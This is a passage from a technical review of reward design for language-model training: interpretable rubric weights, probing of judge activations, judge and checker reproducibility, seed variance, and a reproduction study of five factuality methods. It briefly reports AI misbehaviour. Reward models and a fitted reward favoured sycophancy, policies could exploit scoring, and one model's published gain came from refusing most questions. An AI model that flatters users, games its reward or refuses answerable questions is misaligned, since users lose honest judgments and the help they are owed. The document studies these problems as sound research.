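φ_i is the score of response y on criterion i, and β_i is the weight of that criterion. The sum resembles the usual rubric formula, but the team estimated the weights from data. The model that was to be trained scored the candidate responses on each criterion and also ranked them by how well they followed the constitution. The team then chose the weights that best predicted these rankings, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists.

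With such a reward, a developer can list how much each criterion added to or subtracted from the score of the half-day response. The developer can also find mistakes in the weights before training starts. In the reward fitted to the rankings of Google's Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy, or changing a judgment to please the user, had a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The team turned the weight into a penalty. After training, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same penalty worked for the other two models in the study and for a type of text not used in training.

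The weights still need careful interpretation, because each describes the effect of one criterion when the other 88 scores stay the same. If criteria overlap, a desirable behaviour can get a negative weight, or an undesirable one a positive weight. The team therefore also fitted a version that did not allow such weights, and the results were similar.

A fixed list of criteria also limits what a reward can learn from biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policies, but the readable reward passed on little of it. One of its criteria measures whether a model treats people differently because of their demographic group, but none records which group benefits, so the reward had little way to learn to favour the stereotype.

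It is uncertain how much accuracy this design loses. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the readable rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with ordinary reward models about as well as the ordinary models agreed with each other. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on the other tasks for all three models. But an ordinary reward model can give sycophantic answers high scores, so a readable reward that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. On tests of knowledge and instruction following, the trained models' scores changed little as the team varied the weights, although some were below those of the untrained models.

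Other studies suggest that less explicit scoring can be more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version gives a single rating for the whole rubric, so it leaves no record of how each criterion was judged. ARGO's rubrics became more accurate over training as they dropped explicit weights and overrides and left more to the judge. In both cases, some of the gain in performance came with a score that is harder to explain.

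Gaebler and colleagues selected the best response from a fixed set for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. They did not run reinforcement learning, in which a policy could learn to exploit the scoring. A language model also produces the 89 scores, so a developer can read the weights but not how that model judged a response to be sycophantic. As with any other rubric, the scores do not show behaviour that no criterion covers.

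### Whether a judge's explanation causes its verdict

Many judges explain their verdicts in writing. A judge that gave the half-day response full marks might write that "the calculation is sound and the answer is correct". An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused the verdict. An explanation written first could have influenced it, but so could something the explanation doesn't mention.

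Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such influences in the judges' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, less often than guessing would. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the human labels from a judge's activations, and it was right 84.6 percent of the time.

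Much of that accuracy came from surface features. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9 percent of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

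To find what affects the verdict, the researchers changed activations while the judge was running. Changes about 58 percent of the way through the network could reverse the verdict, although it could not be read directly until about 91 percent. Disabling a few attention heads, which are small components of the attention layers, reduced the judges' bias towards an answer's position by 33 to 54 percent. An explanation that covered only the quality of the two answers would leave out the effect of position.

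Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims: that a probe can find information in the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two and leave the third open. They changed activations rather than written explanations. A more direct test of the explanation's influence would keep the half-day response the same, insert "half a day is 12 hours, so the reasoning is wrong" into the judge's explanation, and see whether the verdict changed. If it did, the explanation would have some influence, though other causes could still contribute.

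The probe on the judges' activations also beat their verdicts by much less where surface features were poor predictors of the right answer. On two benchmarks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores. Rubric rewards usually score answers this way, so reading a judge's activations may do little to improve them.

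## Whether results with each kind of reward can be reproduced

An opaque reward can still be repeatable. A preference reward model, for instance, gives the same response almost exactly the same score every time. A judge model may produce a plain-English explanation of its verdict, but give the opposite verdict when run again on the same input.

"Reproducible" can mean three things:

1. The same response gets the same score again.
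2. The same training recipe produces the same model again.
3. Another team, working from the published description, reaches the same conclusion.

When people say that rules are reproducible, they mean it in the first sense. A program that compares two numbers gives the same result for the same numbers, as long as the program doesn't change.

| Reward | What can change the score of an unchanged response |
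|---|---|
| Answer match | A different version or setting of the checker |
| Code tests | Time limits, or random behaviour in the tested program |
| Preference reward model | Small numerical differences between machines |
| Judge or generative verifier | Sampling, prompt wording, numerical differences, a new model version |
| Fact checker | The same as for a judge, plus new search results |

### Four configurations of a maths checker

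A team that reports only that it used Math-Verify, a popular answer checker from the company Hugging Face, has not fully described its reward, because the checker's settings determine which answers it can read. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how much such details matter by taking stored answers, such as 1/2 written in LaTeX, and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a mistake, and no person or model has to decide whether the two answers match.

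Xin ran four checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 answers:

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) | Answers that got any verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeekMath | 95.2 | 100 |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparisons | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9 | 100 |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8 | 100 |

These rates cover only the forms of answer that each checker is meant to handle. The string comparison is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and always rejects them. Xin's figures imply that acceptance would range from about 42 to 87 percent if every checker were scored on the same 31,266 pairs.

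The two Math-Verify settings gave different results on 49.9 percent of the pairs. Nearly half of these differences involved forms that the plain setting is not meant to handle. The settings still differed on about 36 percent of the remaining pairs.

Trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the default setting's failures, and both settings rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it. The cascade accepted every equivalent answer that it could process but returned no result for the other 12.7 percent. Two teams using the same cascade could therefore have different rewards if one gives such failures a zero and the other discards them.

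A rule can also make the same mistake every time. The cascade allows a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it always accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

Xin did not train any models, and real policies do not produce all these variants equally often. The audit therefore shows that two teams can use different rewards under the same name, but not how much their trained models would differ. A team can easily fix this problem by publishing the checker's code, version and settings.

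### Why a judge's verdict can change

A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one. At temperatures above 0, a model used as a judge can generate different reasoning on each run and reach a different verdict.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Most pairs were much more stable, but for eight of the 29, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and randomized their order, so position bias may explain some of the changes. It took a vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95 percent of the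 time.

Larger judges can also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested judges on a set of conversations, and the most consistent one, a Qwen 3 model, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes judges more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

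Under GRPO, a small random difference between scores can have a large effect. Suppose four rollouts are equally good, but the judge happens to score them 7, 7, 7 and 8. The last rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, as if it were the only correct answer in the group. Random errors like this mostly slow learning, because the policy cannot learn to trigger them.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25 percent of the cases tested. The test covered only ten questions, and some votes may have been so close that the verdict would have changed without the rewording. But if a wording consistently favours one response, repeating the judgment with that wording will not remove the effect.

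Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why commercial models can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of additions inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one a judge model picks and the reasoning that follows, so its verdict on the same answer can vary with the server's load.

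Results can also vary with the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 9 percent, although the models always picked the most likely token. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones largely removes such differences, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), but takes more memory and computation.

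Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the results, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5 percent, which later work reduced to about 34 percent. The outputs can still differ on another type of GPU.

A preference reward model is less sensitive to rounding than a judge that writes out its reasoning. The reward model outputs its score directly, whereas one changed token in the judge's reasoning can alter its verdict.

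### Judges that change or disappear

A team that uses a commercial judge also depends on the company that runs it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four companies grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In every pair, the newer version was significantly harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. During the study, the provider withdrew one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the English essays. All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in how that platform served them.

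If a new version of the judge lowered every score by 133 points, this would not affect GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The shift would matter if a team used a fixed passing score, or if it graded an old policy with the old version and a new policy with the new one. The apparent drop in quality would then come entirely from the judge.

Sunkavalli recommends keeping the judge on one version where possible and regularly regrading the same set of essays. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Averaging repeated grades made a judge's scores more stable but no closer to human scores.

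### The same recipe, a different model

Training can vary between runs even when the reward is repeatable, because the policy samples its rollouts and the software shuffles the prompts. A number called the random seed controls both.

The spread in results between seeds varies widely from project to project. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent three times from the same checkpoint, rewarding only the outcome of each task, and got success rates of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points.

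This spread determines how many runs a team needs to confirm an improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gain, the usual approximation for comparing two recipes is

$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where n is the number of runs of each recipe. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 5 points, a gain of 5 points needs 16 runs of each recipe, and a gain of 2 points needs 99, the same numbers that *What Broke & Why* gives. With σ at 1 point, a 2-point gain needs only about four. A difference of 2 points between two single runs, which is common in this field, may therefore be informative in one project and meaningless in another.

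An average can also hide two very different outcomes. In the experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, ten runs used the same judge and differed only in their seeds, yet five of them collapsed. A team that ran it once could have concluded that the judge was safe or that it was useless, depending on the seed.

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't show whether learned evaluators make training less repeatable than rules do. Exact repetition is possible with either if the software removes every source of randomness, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tools for this. An exact repeat helps find software faults, but it would also reproduce a result that depended on a lucky seed, so runs with new seeds are better evidence that a method works.

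### An attempt to reproduce five factuality methods

The fullest test of whether another team reaches the same conclusion is the study by Amatya and colleagues, published in October 2026. They rebuilt five methods for making a model's answers more factual:

- **FLAME** trains directly on pairs of responses, ranked by factual precision when the prompt asks for facts.
- **FactAlign** labels whole responses and single sentences as desirable or undesirable and trains on the labels.
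- **KnowRL** is the method that rewards refusals above wrong answers.
- **FactGRPO** is the team's name for the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds this estimate to the prompt, and rewards it for answering or refusing accordingly.

The team first tried to follow each original experiment as closely as possible:

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
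|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography factuality over ordinary preference training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in a score combining precision and detail | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on the questions it attempted | 1.9 → 4.6% | 2.0 → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Factual precision of biographies | 25.9 → 47.1% | 35.8 → 36.9% |
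| FAITH | Average gain in precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

No method's results were fully reproduced, but the failures support different conclusions. KnowRL's released model did show the published gain, but only because it refused most of the questions. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, so the original training evidently improved it. The retrained version left out a set of general preference data, and the original paper also reports a small loss without that data. The FactGRPO run was too short to show much about the full method.

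Missing and inconsistent materials caused many of the difficulties. FLAME's developers had not released their code or reward models, and OpenAI had retired the judge they used. Besides its mismatched learning rate, KnowRL's code dropped a tag from the text sent to the fact checker, which cut the number of facts extracted per response from 11.8 to 5.3. For FactAlign, Amatya and colleagues had to use a newly generated version of the benchmark, which shifted every score by about 19 points. They contacted the developers of all five methods about such discrepancies, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time they wrote the paper.

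They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same questions:

| Method | TruthfulQA correct (%) | SimpleQA correct (%) | Biography precision (%) | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 3.4 | 35.1 | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 3.2 | 33.8 | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 3.2 | 34.3 | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 3.2 | 28.1 | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 5.2 | 34.2 | 10.1 |
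| FAITH | 17.0 | 4.9 | 37.4 | 0.4 |

None of the trained models substantially beat the untrained model. FactGRPO and FAITH answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly, but only because they attempted far more. FactGRPO's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 8.9 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the untrained model. FAITH's high precision on biographies came from very short answers with almost no claims. The only other significant gain was 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1, in FactGRPO's combined score for biographies after the team removed irrelevant claims. It was no longer significant when they changed a constant in the scoring formula.

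Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward and concluded that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The evidence about brevity is weaker, because FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3 during supervised fine-tuning on short answers, before the reward had any effect.

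The scores were hard to repeat, partly because VeriScore, when run twice on the same responses, extracted the same claims from fewer than half of them. When the team evaluated one model twice with FactAlign's measure, the results differed by 1.5 points, more than half the gain they were trying to confirm, so they scored both models together on the same prompts. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the untrained model.

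The comparison is limited to one model with 8 billion parameters, trained once per method, with smaller training budgets than the originals and updates only to a small set of added weights. The final training stage also barely changed the models. On the short questions, it left accuracy within 0.7 points of the level reached by supervised fine-tuning alone. The study is therefore good evidence that the published gains are hard to obtain from the published materials, but a weak test of what the rewards could achieve with full training.

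### Problems that rules and learned evaluators share

Results with rule-based rewards can also change when another team measures them. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested released models with the same prompts and answer checker, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. Six of the seven models tested on the 2024 AIME scored lower than their developers had reported. Open-RS3-1.5B fell from 46.7 to 30.9 percent, while DAPO-Qwen-32B rose slightly, from 50.0 to 51.6. The developers had used different measures and settings, so a gap doesn't mean the original number was wrong. The test has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues note that the seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

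Gupta and Joshi found that several central results in their survey come from a single seed, or from one combination of policy and judge. Nearly all the training studies use Qwen models, and some of these models' earlier training data seems to have included popular benchmarks. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the problem and answered it correctly 58 percent of the time, but it never did so on the newer 2025 AIME. It did better than a Llama model on MATH-500 but had no such advantage on SimpleQA, so it is probably not just better at completing text.

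This kind of contamination can make a misleading result easy to reproduce. Several teams have found that training with random rewards improves this Qwen model's score on MATH-500, but they still disagree about why. A team that tested a useless new reward with the same model and benchmark might also see a gain, and others could reproduce it. Testing the reward on a different model family and a newer benchmark would be a much better check than repeating the same experiment.

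### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, and Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that overlaps with it. Neither sorts its items by kind of reward, but most of the items can be sorted that way, as follows. The item on regrading comes from Sunkavalli's advice.

| What to report | Applies to |
|---|---|
| How the program extracts answers, and how often it fails to return a verdict | Mainly rules |
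| The judge's instructions, its output limit, and whether it scores whole responses or single criteria | Learned evaluators |
| Scores for the same responses under several wordings of the instructions | Learned evaluators |
| Results of attacks with empty or misleading answers | Learned evaluators |
| Regular regrading of a fixed set of responses | Learned evaluators, especially commercial ones |
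| The name and version of the evaluator, and of the one that grades the final test | Both |
| False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training | Both, if they accept or reject responses |
| A trusted score alongside the training reward | Both |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best one, and results from several seeds | Both |
| The same number of attempts for the trained and untrained models | Both |
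| How often the model declines to answer, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy | Both |
| More than one model family, and comparisons with random and format-only rewards | Both |
| A benchmark newer than the model, and a test for contamination | Both |
| Checked reference answers, and the released code and verdicts | Both, where they use references |

Rules have fewer items of their own than learned rewards do, and most of these only require publishing files. The items shared by both kinds of reward are much more demanding because they require extra training runs. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds. By the formula above, the smallest gain that three runs of each recipe can reliably detect is about 2.3 standard deviations. That is 2.3 points if results vary between seeds as little as in *MLToolBench*, but more than 11 points if they vary as much as in *What Broke &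 Why*.

If a company withdraws a model that was used as a judge, other teams can't repeat the training, however well it was reported. Saved responses and verdicts would let them check the published scores, but a new training run produces new responses that need new verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments used the commercial model GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so repeating them depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it. Aggarwal and colleagues built their trained judge from models with public weights, which other teams can keep and run themselves.
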